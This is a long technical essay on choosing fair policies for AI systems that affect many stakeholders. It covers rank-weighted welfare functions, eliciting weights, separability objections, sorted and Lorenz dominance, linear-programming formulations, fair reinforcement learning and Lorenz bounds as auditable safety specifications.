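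A quicker method focuses on the available options. It finds the option with the smallest regret, where regret is the most score that choosing an option could lose under any weights still possible. The decision-maker then compares this option with its strongest rival. In tests with 10 stakeholders and 50 items to select from, about 5 of these comparisons reduced the regret to below 10% of its initial level. The halving method needed about 17 questions, and 30 random questions were not enough. The quicker method needs fewer questions because the best option often becomes clear while several weights are still uncertain.

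In these tests, a computer simulated all the answers from hidden weights, without error. Real people contradict themselves, and one wrong answer can permanently exclude the right weights. Large populations also require too many questions. At an error of 5%, the halving method's upper bound for a million stakeholders is 5 million questions. A much better method for learning weights in general seems unlikely. For ordinary weighted sums of d attributes, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that the number of pairwise questions must grow at least in proportion to d·log(1/ε) in the worst case, where ε is the permitted error. If the weights come from a one-parameter family, however, five questions are enough to narrow the parameter to about 3% of its initial range.

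Weights can also be inferred from past decisions instead of questions. *A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion* looks for weights under which each observed choice was the best one available. Non-increasing weights cannot explain every choice. If an official picked D from the running example's menu, none would fit, because C beats D under all of them except equal weights, and under equal weights B beats both. Yaari proposed inferring a policymaker's weights from the tax system, assuming that taxes impose an equal sacrifice on everyone, though he called the idea controversial himself. If lobbying shaped the taxes, the inferred weights will also reflect the lobbying.

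### Policies with uncertain outcomes

Most AI policies have uncertain outcomes, and it matters whether we average over them before or after sorting the utilities. In an example from Nebel, one option gives two people 3 each. The other gives one of them 8 and the other 0, with a coin toss to decide who gets which. With a weight of 3/4 on the worse-off person and 1/4 on the better-off, the safe option scores 3. The coin toss scores 2 if we sort first, however it lands, but 4 if we average first, because each person's expected utility is 4.

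In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) average each stakeholder's returns before combining them across stakeholders. They adjust the action probabilities of an already trained policy to raise a generalized Gini function of the stakeholders' expected returns, and argue that maximizing the expected score instead cannot ensure fairness. This approach suits decisions that recur often enough for luck to even out, such as traffic light timing. It is less suitable for a single irreversible decision. In Nebel's example, one of the two people is certain to end up with nothing.

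Scoring each outcome first has a drawback too. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends rank weights with an impartial observer who, unlike Harsanyi's, is more cautious than expected-utility theory allows. Nebel tests this argument with two people who each give weight 3/4 to their own worse result and 1/4 to their better one. One plan gives them (32, 32) or (56, 24) with equal probability, and another gives (32, 28) or (60, 32). Both people prefer the second plan, by 39 to 38 and by 29 to 26. But scoring the outcomes first and then applying the same weights to the scores gives 32 for the first plan and 31.5 for the second, so the rule selects the plan that both people consider worse. Weithman's *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) points out that Buchak's defence depends on a version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption.

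### People whom the choice does not affect

The main objection to OWAs arises even without uncertainty. Because a person's weight depends on their position, the utilities of people who have nothing at stake can determine the result. Suppose an AI system has to choose between two maintenance schedules for a power grid that serves two towns. Schedule P gives the towns 3 and 9, and schedule Q gives them 4 and 7. A third town has its own generator, so its utility is the same under both schedules. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the scores are:

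| Third town's utility | Schedule P | Schedule Q | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | P |
| 5 | 4.8 | 4.9 | Q |
| 10 | 6.2 | 6.1 | P |

Q gives the first town 1 more and the second town 2 less, so Q scores higher only if the first town's weight is more than twice the second's. This happens when the third town is in the middle, leaving weights of 0.5 and 0.2 for the others. There is no obvious reason why the third town's generator should influence maintenance in the other two.

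The effect can be large in big populations. If the first two towns are the only stakeholders, the standard Gini weights count the worse-off one three times as much as the other, and Q wins. Adding a thousand unaffected towns that are better off than both lowers the ratio from 3 to about 1.001. The function then weights the two towns almost equally, as a utilitarian would, and P wins.

The objection rests on separability, the principle that people who fare the same under two policies should not affect how the policies compare. Rules that add up f(u) over everyone's utility u satisfy it, because unaffected people contribute the same amount to both sums. Total utility, with f(u) = u, ranks P above Q by 12 to 11. Atkinson's family uses f(u) = u^(1−ε)/(1−ε), where a higher ε gives more priority to the worse-off. At ε = 1/2 it ranks schedules by the sum of square roots, and P is still ahead, by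 4.73 to 4.65. At ε = 1, f is instead the logarithm, and the ranking follows the product of the utilities, as in John Nash's bargaining solution, which puts Q ahead by 28 to 27. None of these results depends on the third town. Leximin is also separable, but the OWAs that approximate it are not.

Atkinson's and Nash's rules have the drawback of requiring a meaningful zero. In the running example, Nash's product is higher for C than for B, by 125 to 108. If we add 10 to every utility, it is higher for B, by 3,648 to 3,375. The same change raises every policy's OWA score by 10, so the OWA ranking stays the same. An exponential f would remove the dependence on the zero, but multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number could then change the ranking.

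This problem is general. Suppose a complete ranking satisfies separability, outcome anonymity, Pareto dominance and a minimal equity condition, and does not depend on the common zero and unit of the utility scale. The economists Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that such a ranking must either be leximin or follow total utility whenever totals differ. A developer who wants to give the worse-off moderate priority therefore has to give up separability or find a more informative scale. Utilities that come from ratings or a reward model rarely have a meaningful zero, which is a practical argument for OWAs.

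Separability also affects what a developer may infer from one judgement. Karsu and colleagues imagine a planner who prefers (2, 7, 8) to (3, 4, 8). Under a separable rule, the planner must also prefer (2, 7, 1) to (3, 4, 1), since only the unaffected third person's utility changes. With weights proportional to 2, 1 and 0, (2, 7, 8) scores 11 and (3, 4, 8) scores 10, but (2, 7, 1) scores 4 and (3, 4, 1) scores 5. A developer who wrongly assumes separability will therefore attribute to the planner preferences they don't hold.

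Defenders of OWAs question whether separability should apply to populations. Karsu and colleagues accept it for an individual's risks, where only one of the possible outcomes will happen and the others need not matter, but in a population everyone's outcome is real. They also mention that other people's disadvantage may distress people. That argument is weaker when the utilities are comprehensive, because they already include the distress, and anyone who feels it counts as affected. Gajdos doubts that everyone would accept separability and prefers generalized Gini functions because their weaker axioms accommodate a wider range of opinions.

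A more direct reply is that asking which schedule is better for two towns is different from asking which is better for three. If a group's welfare depends mostly on its worse-off members, the third town helps determine who those members are, even if the schedules don't affect it. The two-town question still has an answer that doesn't depend on the third town. This reply is coherent, but it makes every result relative to a list of stakeholders. A developer who uses an OWA should therefore settle that list before seeing how the policies score, because anyone who can add unaffected people to it may be able to change which policy wins.

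## How many policies remain after sorting

An ordered weighted average always finds a best policy, apart from ties, but someone must first set its weights. Sorted dominance and Lorenz dominance need no weights, so a developer can use them to narrow the set of policies before anyone argues about weights. How much they narrow it depends on how the policies differ. Outcome anonymity can account for most of the reduction when some policies are better overall than others, but it eliminates no policies when they all divide the same total.

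### Independent draws

Suppose again that all utilities under two policies, P and Q, are independent draws from one continuous distribution. With n stakeholders, P Pareto-dominates Q with probability 2⁻ⁿ and sorted-dominates Q with probability 1/(n + 1), which falls much more slowly as n grows.

To prove this, we list all 2n utilities from lowest to highest and label each with its policy. Every arrangement of n Ps and n Qs is equally likely, because all the utilities come from the same distribution. P sorted-dominates Q exactly when the first Q comes before the first P, the second Q before the second P, and so on, which means that the Ps never outnumber the Qs as we read up from the lowest utility. With two stakeholders there are six arrangements, and only QQPP and QPQP meet this condition, so the probability is 1/3.

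For larger n, this is the classic ballot problem, which asks how often a candidate in a tied election never falls behind during the count. Counting the arrangements that fail is easier. Each of these has a first point where the Ps outnumber the Qs by one, so the rest of the list contains one more Q than P. If we swap the two letters throughout the rest, the whole list has n + 1 Ps and n − 1 Qs. We can reverse the swap because in any list with n + 1 Ps and n − 1 Qs, the Ps must outnumber the Qs at some point. So there are as many failures as there are arrangements of n + 1 Ps and n − 1 Qs. That number is n/(n + 1) times the number of arrangements of n Ps and n Qs, so 1/(n + 1) of the arrangements pass.

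Since Q is equally likely to dominate P, the two policies are comparable with probability 2/(n + 1):

| Stakeholders | Comparable under Pareto dominance | Comparable under sorted dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 20 | 2 in a million | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | practically never | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | practically never | 2 in a million |

A menu of 1,000 policies contains 499,500 pairs. With 20 stakeholders, Pareto dominance ranks about one of these pairs on average, and sorted dominance ranks about 47,600. The difference is due entirely to outcome anonymity. The number of ranked pairs doesn't determine how many policies survive, because one good policy can eliminate hundreds of others.

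With a million stakeholders, sorted dominance ranks only about one pair of policies in the whole menu. By the union bound, any given policy survives with probability above 99.9%, so sorting eliminates about as few policies with a million people as the Pareto test does with twenty.

However, the developer's choice among the remaining policies hardly matters in that case to anyone who accepts outcome anonymity, except perhaps for its effect on a few people at the extremes. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how much a random sample is likely to differ from the distribution it came from. For a million stakeholders, it implies that the share of people below any given utility level almost certainly differs by less than 0.4 percentage points between two such policies.

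Sorted dominance, like Pareto dominance, is more effective when stakeholders' interests are correlated. If 1,000 stakeholders form five equal blocs whose members have identical utilities, each bloc's utility appears 200 times in the sorted vector, so the comparison is the same as for five people. The probability that two policies are comparable is then 1/3 instead of 0.2%.

### When one policy is better at every quantile

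In practice, some policies are better than others, so their utilities rarely come from the same distribution. Suppose utilities under Q are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and utilities under P are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1. P is then better at every quantile. The 10% quantile, for example, is the utility that the worst-off tenth of people fall below.

If each person's two utilities are independent, each person has a 59.5% chance of being better off under P. The probability that P Pareto-dominates Q is therefore about 1 in 32,000 for 20 stakeholders, and less than 1 in 10²²⁵ for 1,000. Sorted dominance becomes more likely as the population grows. By the same inequality as before, P sorted-dominates Q with probability above 98% for 1,000 stakeholders and above 99.9% for 2,000. A larger population brings each policy's sorted vector closer to its underlying distribution, so an advantage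 at every quantile of the distribution is more likely to appear at every rank of the sorted vector.

The advantage has to extend to the bottom of the distribution. If P and Q had the same distribution among the worst-off 1%, the lowest utility of all would be about equally likely to occur under either policy. P could then dominate with a probability of at most about one half, however much better it was for the other 99%.

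If the two quantile curves cross, neither policy is likely to sorted-dominate the other in a large population. Lorenz dominance may still rank them, because it assumes the transfer principle as well as anonymity. Suppose utilities are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.1 under one policy and between 0 and 1.2 under another. The first policy is better for the worst-off two thirds of positions and worse for the rest, so sorted dominance can't rank them. But the first policy has the higher running total at every position, so in a large population it almost certainly Lorenz-dominates the second.

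### Comparing countries by income

*Rank dominance and international comparisons of income distributions* (Bishop, Formby and Thistle, 1991) compared national income distributions in two international data sets. Sorted dominance ranked about 75–78% of the pairs of countries, and generalized Lorenz dominance ranked about 82–84%, according to figures reported in Moore's *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure*. Pareto dominance could not rank any of the pairs, because a person in Japan, for example, has no particular counterpart in France.

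Anonymity therefore accounted for most of the rankings in these data, and the transfer principle added only a few percentage points. The transfer principle contributed more in *International Comparisons of Welfare and Poverty*, where Bishop, Formby and Smith (1993) applied statistical tests to ten western countries. Sorted dominance ranked more than half of the pairs, and generalized Lorenz dominance ranked another quarter. When they compared only the lower part of each distribution, to study poverty, they could rank up to 98% of the pairs.

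Moore notes that some of the most interesting pairs remain unranked. Japan's distribution dominated 16 others but could not be ranked against 9. He also thinks that generalized Lorenz dominance gives equality very little weight, because it never conflicts with a rule that ranks countries by average income and considers inequality only when averages are equal.

These percentages are probably too optimistic for a menu of AI policies. One country's average income can be several times another's, so one country is often ahead at every quantile. A developer's final candidates are likely to be much closer together, because someone has usually discarded the bad ones already.

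### Dividing a fixed total

Policies that divide a fixed total are the opposite case. Perny and colleagues construct an example in which a policy makes N decisions. Each decision in effect gives a reward to one of two people, and the rewards double each time, from 1 to 2 to 4 and so on. Every policy then yields a vector (x, 2ᴺ − 1 − x), where x can be any whole number from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1. All 2ᴺ vectors are Pareto efficient because they have the same total.

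With 20 decisions there are 1,048,576 vectors. Sorting pairs each vector with its mirror image, which leaves 524,288 distinct vectors, none of which sorted-dominates another. Adding the transfer principle leaves only the most equal division, in which one person gets 524,287 and the other 524,288. Two mirror-image vectors give this division, and they share one sorted vector.

Lorenz dominance narrows the choice of policies less when more people are affected. When two people divide a fixed total, the more equal division always dominates. With more people, one division may be better than another for the worst-off person but worse for the two worst-off together, so neither dominates. Mathematicians call the Lorenz comparison of vectors with equal totals majorization. Physicists have studied how often majorization ranks two random vectors, because it determines which quantum states can be converted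 into which others.

Cunden, Facchi and colleagues (2020), in *Generic aspects of the resource theory of quantum coherence*, simulated a million pairs of random vectors for each of several sizes n from 2 to 1,024, with all divisions of the total equally likely. The probability that the first vector in a pair dominates the second fell roughly in proportion to n^−0.405, so doubling the number of people cuts it by about a quarter. If this pattern held from n = 2, where the probability is 1/2, it would give about 4% for 1,000 people. Cunden and colleagues also proved that the probability approaches zero as n grows.

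The proven rate is much slower. *Entangled states are typically incomparable* (Jain, Kwan and Michelen, 2024) shows that the probability of comparability is at most a constant times (log n/n)^(1/16). This factor is still about one half at a million people, so the bound has little practical value. The paper's discussion of the proof explains why comparability becomes rare. Each vector is equally likely to be ahead in any one running total, and the results for totals that are far enough apart are nearly independent. The probability that a given vector is ahead in all m of these totals is therefore roughly 2⁻ᵐ, which shrinks as the population grows because a larger population has room for more of them.

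Sorting still makes a large difference. Cunden, Czartowski and colleagues (2024), in *Relative volume of comparable pairs under semigroup majorization*, calculate the probability when the running totals follow a fixed order of people, starting with person 1. For any continuous distribution that treats people alike, it is exactly 1/n, or 0.1% for 1,000 people. The n differences between the two vectors add up to zero, so if they are arranged in a circle, exactly one starting point keeps every running total at zero or above, the one just after the lowest running total. All n starting points are equally likely, so the probability is 1/n.

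Cunden and colleagues also prove that, in a large population, the running totals of two random vectors, measured as fractions of the overall total, almost coincide. As with independent draws, most pairs are incomparable, but the two distributions in a pair are nearly the same. The result concerns totals that start from the best-off person, and it doesn't guarantee that the few worst-off people fare equally well under both policies.

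None of these results covers Lorenz dominance between independent draws with different totals. For such draws, the probability that a given policy Lorenz-dominates another is at least 1/(n + 1), because sorted dominance implies Lorenz dominance, and at most 1/2 by symmetry. For two people whose utilities follow an exponential distribution, a direct calculation gives 3/8, compared with 1/3 for sorted dominance. The transfer principle ranks few additional pairs in this small case because sorted dominance already ranks most pairs.

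### Exponentially many survivors

Lorenz dominance can also leave a very large number of options, even with just two people. In a second example from Perny and colleagues, the possible vectors are (x, 3·2ᴺ − 2x), where x runs from 0 to 2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1. The first person is always worse off, and each unit they gain takes two units from the second person. A higher x therefore raises the minimum but lowers the total, so no vector Lorenz-dominates another, and with N = 30 more than 500 million vectors remain.

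Only two of the 500 million vectors are ever needed to maximize a generalized Gini function. Such a function gives each vector a score of w1·x + w2·(3·2ᴺ − 2x), so the highest x scores best if w1 is more than twice w2, and x = 0 scores best if w1 is less than twice w2. Sums of concave functions can select vectors in between. For example, if we raise each utility to the power 0.7 and add the results, the best x is about halfway along the range.

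A developer can also replace the full set with an approximate cover. At a tolerance of 5%, a cover of the Lorenz-undominated policies contains, for each of them, a policy that would match or exceed all its running totals if we raised the cover policy's own totals by 5%. A Pareto cover does the same with the utilities themselves. Perny and colleagues build such covers by dividing the space of vectors into cells whose sides grow by a constant percentage and keeping at most one policy per cell. For two people, they also calculate the smallest possible covers. Their results for the second example with N = 30 are as follows:

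| Cover | 5% tolerance | 10% tolerance | 20% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, from the grid | 361 | 194 | 104 |
| Lorenz, from the grid | 17 | 9 | 5 |
| Pareto, smallest possible | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| Lorenz, smallest possible | 4 | 2 | 1 |

At a 5% tolerance, the smallest cover contains 15 policies under Pareto dominance and 4 under Lorenz dominance. Lorenz dominance looks about 21 times as selective on the grid, but most of that difference comes from how the grid works. More importantly, this modest tolerance reduces hundreds of millions of vectors to a handful under either criterion.

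That may not help with a large population, because the upper bound on a cover's size grows exponentially with the number of stakeholders. With only three people, utilities up to 10,000 and a tolerance of 10%, the Pareto grid has 941,192 cells and the Lorenz grid has 186,935. Many cells may be empty, but searching them soon becomes impractical as the number of stakeholders grows.

### Planning transport for up to ten groups

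Michailidis and colleagues tested Lorenz dominance on a more realistic problem. A program plans a public transport line by moving from cell to cell across a map of Xi'an, with 841 cells, or Amsterdam, with 1,645. The line can have up to 20 steps in Xi'an and 10 in Amsterdam. The researchers divided the cells into 2 to 10 equal-sized groups by average house price. A group's utility is the share of its travel demand that the line satisfies.

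The experiments compared two kinds of neural network that each learn a set of policies. Both take a desired utility vector as input and learn to choose actions that achieve it. A Pareto Conditioned Network learns from past lines close to the best Pareto-undominated ones found so far. A Lorenz Conditioned Network selects its lines by Lorenz dominance instead. Each network trained for up to 30,000 steps, and the results cover five runs with different random seeds.

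In Xi'an, the Pareto network learned fewer than ten undominated policies for up to three groups, but more than sixty for ten groups. The Lorenz network learned fewer than ten throughout. Other measures suggest that it did not simply miss good policies. One is hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible utility vectors a set of policies dominates. Hypervolume normally favours a method that searches for the whole Pareto frontier, but the Lorenz network scored higher with more than four groups, and the Pareto network's score collapsed with more than seven. Michailidis and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of Pareto-undominated policies, which makes the Pareto network's task harder.

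The size of the set also depended on the training method. One variant trains the network on the past lines closest to an ideal point. To find that point, the program takes the line with the highest total utility and divides that total equally among the groups. This variant learned few policies for up to six groups, but with more groups its set grew almost as large as the Pareto network's. Another variant, which uses the average of the undominated vectors as its ideal point, learned fewer than ten policies throughout. The number of policies a network found may therefore differ from the number of undominated lines that exist.

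Ten groups are also far fewer than the thousands or millions of people an AI policy may affect. Dividing a city into ten price bands makes the problem manageable, but it treats everyone in a band as a single stakeholder. A line that fully serves half the people in a band and ignores the rest gets the same score as one that meets half of each person's demand.

### A short list for many welfare functions

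Instead of keeping every undominated policy, a developer could keep a short list that contains a nearly optimal policy for each welfare function that someone might reasonably choose. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, call such a list a portfolio. They study the p-means, which score a utility vector u by

((u1ᵖ + … + unᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

These functions rank policies the same way as Atkinson's family, with p = 1 − ε. They run from the ordinary average at p = 1, through the geometric mean at p = 0, to the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity.

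A portfolio has quality α if, for every p up to 1, at least one of its policies achieves a fraction α of the best possible score. Kim and colleagues prove that the number of policies needed is at most proportional to ln κ/ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards. The number of stakeholders does not appear in this bound.

A policy's p-mean never falls as p rises. We start with the policy that maximizes the minimum utility and then increase p. Its score can only improve, so it remains good enough until the best possible score has grown by a factor of 1/α. We then add the policy that is best for the current p and continue. The best possible score can grow by a factor of at most κ over the whole range, which limits the number of additions. If utilities lie between 1 and 100 and α is 0.9, 44 policies are enough for any number of stakeholders.

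The same argument applies to the Donaldson–Weymark family of ordered weighted averages, because a policy's score never falls as the parameter δ decreases towards 1. A developer who has chosen that family but not a value of δ could therefore offer decision-makers a short list of policies instead of asking them to choose an abstract number.

In practice, even fewer policies may be enough. Kim and colleagues tested portfolios on three problems and never needed more than ten policies to come close to the best score for every p:

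- In a simulated natural disaster with 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, four policies achieved at least 99.8% of the best score for every p they checked. Four randomly chosen policies achieved 61% on average.
- In an Indian health programme that decides which mothers receive calls from health workers, one policy achieved 92% and two achieved 98%.
- In a simulation of a taxi serving four routes, three policies achieved 97% and ten achieved 99%, but a portfolio of eight achieved only 87%. Kim and colleagues think that randomness in training probably explains the drop.

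In all three problems, the best score is the best among a finite set of already trained policies, so a better policy outside that set would lower these percentages.

A more ambitious aim is to find one policy that is nearly optimal for every symmetric concave function. Ashish Goel and Adam Meyerson studied this problem in 2006 using approximate majorization. Suppose utilities are nonnegative, and every running total of a policy x is at least a fraction α of the highest that any policy achieves for that total. Then x achieves at least a fraction α of the best score under every generalized Gini function, because these functions are sums of running totals with nonnegative coefficients. The same guarantee holds when the score is the sum of f over the utilities, for any non-decreasing concave function f with f(0) ≥ 0. This is because x scores at least as high as any other policy would with its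 utilities multiplied by α, and that multiplication leaves at least a fraction α of the other policy's score.

Such a policy may not exist for a high α. If the menu consists of (1, 1) and (0, 100), the first policy achieves only 2% of the highest total, and the second leaves the worst-off person with nothing. An even lottery between them gives expected utilities of 0.5 and 50.5, so the lowest utility and the total are each about half of the best available. A portfolio that contains both policies avoids this loss, but somebody still has to choose one of them.

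All these guarantees are percentages of a score, so they depend on where the utility scale is zero. If we add 1,000 to utilities that lie between 1 and 100, κ falls from 100 to about 1.1. Any policy then achieves at least 90% of the best p-mean, even one that leaves every stakeholder at the bottom of the original scale.

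## Computing and certifying sorted objectives

So far we have compared policies from a fixed list, where we knew each policy's utilities and could sort them. A developer who is still designing a policy has to search an infinite set of candidates, and the worst-off person may change from one candidate to the next, so an optimiser can't sort the utilities first and then maximise. It can still handle generalized Gini functions and Lorenz constraints with linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a linear function under linear constraints.

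### A running total as a linear program

A policy with utilities z1, …, zn satisfies Lk(z) ≥ η exactly when every group of k people has a combined utility of at least η. Each condition is linear, but there are too many of them. For example, twenty people can form 184,756 different groups of ten.

Perny and colleagues use a much shorter formulation, which they take from the operations researchers Włodzimierz Ogryczak and Tomasz Śliwiński. It starts by writing Lk(z) as the smallest possible value of

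a1·z1 + … + an·zn,

where the numbers ai lie between 0 and 1 and add up to k. The smallest value comes from putting ai = 1 on the k worst-off people and 0 on everyone else. For policy B in the running example, with utilities (2, 6, 9), and k = 2, it is 2 + 6 = 8.

This version doesn't work as a constraint. If we ask the solver for any ai that bring the sum to at least 7, it can simply pick the best-off people. Policy A would pass with 9 + 5 = 14, although its L2 is only 6. The remedy is to switch to the dual program, which has the same optimal value but reaches it from below:

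maximise k·t − (b1 + … + bn), subject to bi ≥ t − zi and bi ≥ 0.

Here t is a threshold, and bi is at least person i's shortfall from it. For B with k = 2 and t = 6, the shortfalls are 4, 0 and 0, so k·t − (b1 + … + bn) is 12 − 4 = 8. For t = 5 it is 7. No threshold can give more than Lk, because each of the k worst-off people has at least t − bi, so together they have at least k·t minus the sum of all the bi. Any t and bi the solver finds with k·t − (b1 + … + bn) ≥ η therefore guarantee that Lk(z) ≥ η. Setting t to the utility in position k and each bi to the exact shortfall gives Lk exactly, so the constraints never exclude a policy with Lk(z) ≥ η.

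### Searching over policies

Perny and colleagues add these constraints to the usual linear program for a Markov decision process. Its variables x(s, a) give the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with visits discounted by a factor γ for each step into the future. One equation per state keeps the visits consistent:

visits to s = probability of starting in s + γ × expected arrivals in s.

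Person i's utility zi is the sum of ri(s, a)·x(s, a) over all states and actions, where ri is that person's reward and x(s, a) measures how often the policy visits state s and takes action a. The objective and constraints are linear in x, so the solver can, for example, maximise total utility while keeping other such sums above chosen bounds. The policy's probability of taking action a in state s is the share of visits to s in which it takes a.

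The running example becomes a small case of this if the developer may choose among the four policies by lottery. Suppose the goal is to maximize total expected utility while keeping each person's at 4 or above. The best lottery uses B with probability 5/7 and A with probability 2/7, which gives expected utilities of (4, 4.57, 7.86) and a total of 16.43.

A helps here even though sorted dominance eliminated it, because it is very good for person 1, whom B treats worst. The two policies therefore compensate for each other in a lottery. With only B and C, the policies that Lorenz dominance leaves, the best total is 15.67. A developer who intends to randomise should apply sorted or Lorenz dominance to the lotteries, not to the menu beforehand. Removing Pareto-dominated policies in advance is safe, because the dominating policy can replace the dominated one in any lottery without making anyone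 worse off.

Perny and colleagues used their program to build approximate covers of the Lorenz-undominated policies. For each cell of the grid, the solver searches for a policy whose running totals reach the cell's lower corner and skips all other cells that this policy covers. An alternative method covers the Pareto-efficient policies first and then discards those that others Lorenz-dominate. On random problems with 3 objectives, 50 states and 5 actions, the direct method took 5.4 seconds at a tolerance of 5%, while the alternative took 265.7 seconds. At 20%, the times were 4.2 and 101.7 seconds.

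Such covers become impractical as the number of stakeholders grows, but a developer who has already chosen weights or a list of lower bounds needs to solve only one linear program.

### Policies that may not randomise

Some developers will want a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Such a policy may be easier to audit, and a random choice of who loses electricity may be hard to defend in public. Requiring a deterministic policy adds a yes-or-no variable to the program for each action in each state. Deciding whether some deterministic policy Lorenz-dominates a given vector is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

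Dividing a series of rewards between two people illustrates the difficulty, if each reward must go to one of them. If the rewards can have any sizes and add up to S, reaching running totals of S/2 and S requires splitting them into two piles of equal value. Deciding whether this is possible is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. A randomised policy avoids the problem by tossing a coin for each reward, which gives each person S/2 in expectation, though their actual totals may differ. The worst case may also be rare in practice. Perny and colleagues report that their approach remained efficient for deterministic policies on reasonably large problems.

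Anonymity can add combinatorial work. If a planner prefers one distribution to another, outcome anonymity extends this preference to every rearrangement of both, so one answer about ten people implies millions of comparisons. Karsu and colleagues prove results that make it unnecessary to list them all, and they use linear programs to test which other rankings follow from the planner's answers.

### Large populations

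Each of the n running totals needs its own threshold and n shortfalls, so constraining all of them adds about n² variables, or a million for 1,000 stakeholders and a trillion for a million stakeholders.

Most ordered weighted averages need far fewer extra variables. A generalized Gini function can be written as a sum of the running totals Lk, each multiplied by wk − wk+1, which is zero when two neighbouring positions have the same weight. If the weights take only m distinct levels, at most m running totals remain, and the program needs about m·n extra variables. This works only if no coefficient is negative. The median has a negative coefficient, so the solver could raise the score without limit by choosing extreme thresholds.

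The standard Gini weights fall at every position, so they have n levels. We can reduce these to 20 by dividing the positions into 20 equal blocks and giving each position the average weight of its block. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, this changes no policy's score by more than 0.001. For a million stakeholders, it reduces the number of extra variables from a trillion to about 20 million.

A solver can also enforce the bound on Lk without extra variables. It first solves the problem without the bound and sorts the resulting utilities. If the utilities of the k worst-off people sum to less than the bound, it adds a constraint on that group's total and solves again. This works well when only a few groups ever come near the bound.

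The problem becomes smaller still when people are interchangeable in the model. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, study a platform that coordinates many participants, such as a taxi company and its drivers. They prove that if all participants have the same rewards and dynamics, maximising an anonymous concave function of their expected returns reduces to maximising the average. This is because randomly shuffling the participants' labels before a policy starts gives each of them the average of the original expected returns, and moving everyone to the average never lowers an anonymous concave function.

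The model then only has to track how many participants are in each state. A hundred participants with three possible states each have 3¹⁰⁰ joint states, a number with 48 digits, but only 5,151 different sets of counts. Tu and colleagues add a rule that assigns the chosen actions to individuals at random, because the counts can be fair even if the same driver always gets the worst job.

This applies to drivers who differ only in location, but not to the household with the dialysis machine, whose losses in a power cut are unlike anyone else's. A developer can still use the idea within each type of stakeholder, where a type is a group of people with identical interests and prospects. If a million stakeholders fall into 200 types, the program needs one shortfall per type for each running total, multiplied by the number of people in that type.

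### Learning from experience

Linear programs need an explicit list of states and transition probabilities. When the list is unavailable or too long, developers use reinforcement learning. In 2020, Umer Siddique, Paul Weng and Matthieu Zimmer adapted deep reinforcement learning algorithms to maximise a generalized Gini function. As long as the ranking of people's returns stays the same, such a function is an ordinary weighted sum of those returns. A learning algorithm can therefore sort its current estimates, assign the weights by rank, improve the weighted sum slightly and sort again.

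That approach fixes the weights before training. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one network that takes the weights as an input, so decision-makers can choose them later. They show that an optimal policy for a generalized Gini function also maximises some ordinary weighted sum of the objectives, so they can build on existing methods for such sums.

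Ties complicate this. Suppose one policy gives two people (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). An even lottery between them is best for every Gini function with decreasing weights, but it only ties with the two pure policies when both people have equal weights, so a learner that maximises the weighted sum may return any of the three. The paper therefore includes a method for learning randomised policies.

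It can also help to give a policy a record of what each person has received. In an example from Siddique and colleagues' work on adjusting already trained policies, if two people have accumulated 10 and 2, the next unit should go to the second person, but after 2 and 10 it should go to the first. The current state may be identical in both cases, so they add the accumulated returns to the state and reward each step by the resulting change in the Gini score.

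These changes add up to the score of the final returns, so the method maximises the expected score. The stated goal is the score of expected returns, which can be higher. In Nebel's coin toss, the expected score was 2 and the score of expected returns was 4. Because the function is concave, the expected score never exceeds the score of expected returns, so raising it raises a lower bound on the stated goal.

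A small second network estimates how much each action will eventually add to the score. At deployment, the method shifts the original policy's probabilities towards actions with higher estimates. In a simulation of two endangered species, sea otters and the abalones they eat, the adjusted policies protected the smaller population better than policies trained directly on the Gini function. In a second simulation, an agent harvests four crops on a grid. These are the average results for PPO, a standard training algorithm:

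| Policy | Total reward | Worst crop | Best crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximise the total | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Same policy, adjusted at deployment | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained on the Gini function | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The adjustment raised the total but left the worst crop close to zero. A likely reason is that the second network's estimates are based on the original policy taking over again after the next step. Walking to a neglected crop helps only if the agent keeps going, so the first step earns little credit. Direct training was also unreliable, leaving the worst crop at 0.00 and 0.05 with two other standard algorithms.

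These tests had two to four objectives. With a million stakeholders, the second network would need a million accumulated returns as input, unless the developer merged people into groups.

### Lorenz bounds as a safety specification

A safety specification can set lower bounds on selected running totals without any prior agreement on weights. For a grid serving a million people, with utilities between 0 and 1, it might require a total utility of at least 3,000 for the worst-off 10,000 people and at least 600,000 for the whole population. If it requires every running total to be at least as high as under the present system, any policy that meets it scores at least as high as the present system under every generalized Gini function.

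The dual program also makes the result easy to audit. Given the utilities and one threshold t per bound, an auditor only has to check that k·t minus the sum of the shortfalls below t reaches the bound. If no randomised policy can meet all the bounds, linear programming provides multipliers that prove this by combining the constraints into a contradiction.

Such a check covers only the arithmetic, and the utilities still come from the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. For Lorenz bounds, this means that every stakeholder must appear in the model. If it leaves out people who are badly affected, the running totals will be too high.

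The verifier must also bound the errors in the utilities. If each utility is correct to within 0.01, then Lk is correct to within 0.01k, and the average for the worst-off k people is correct to within 0.01. For a conservative result, the verifier can replace each utility with a proven lower bound. The running totals then can't exceed their true values, because raising anyone's utility never lowers a running total.

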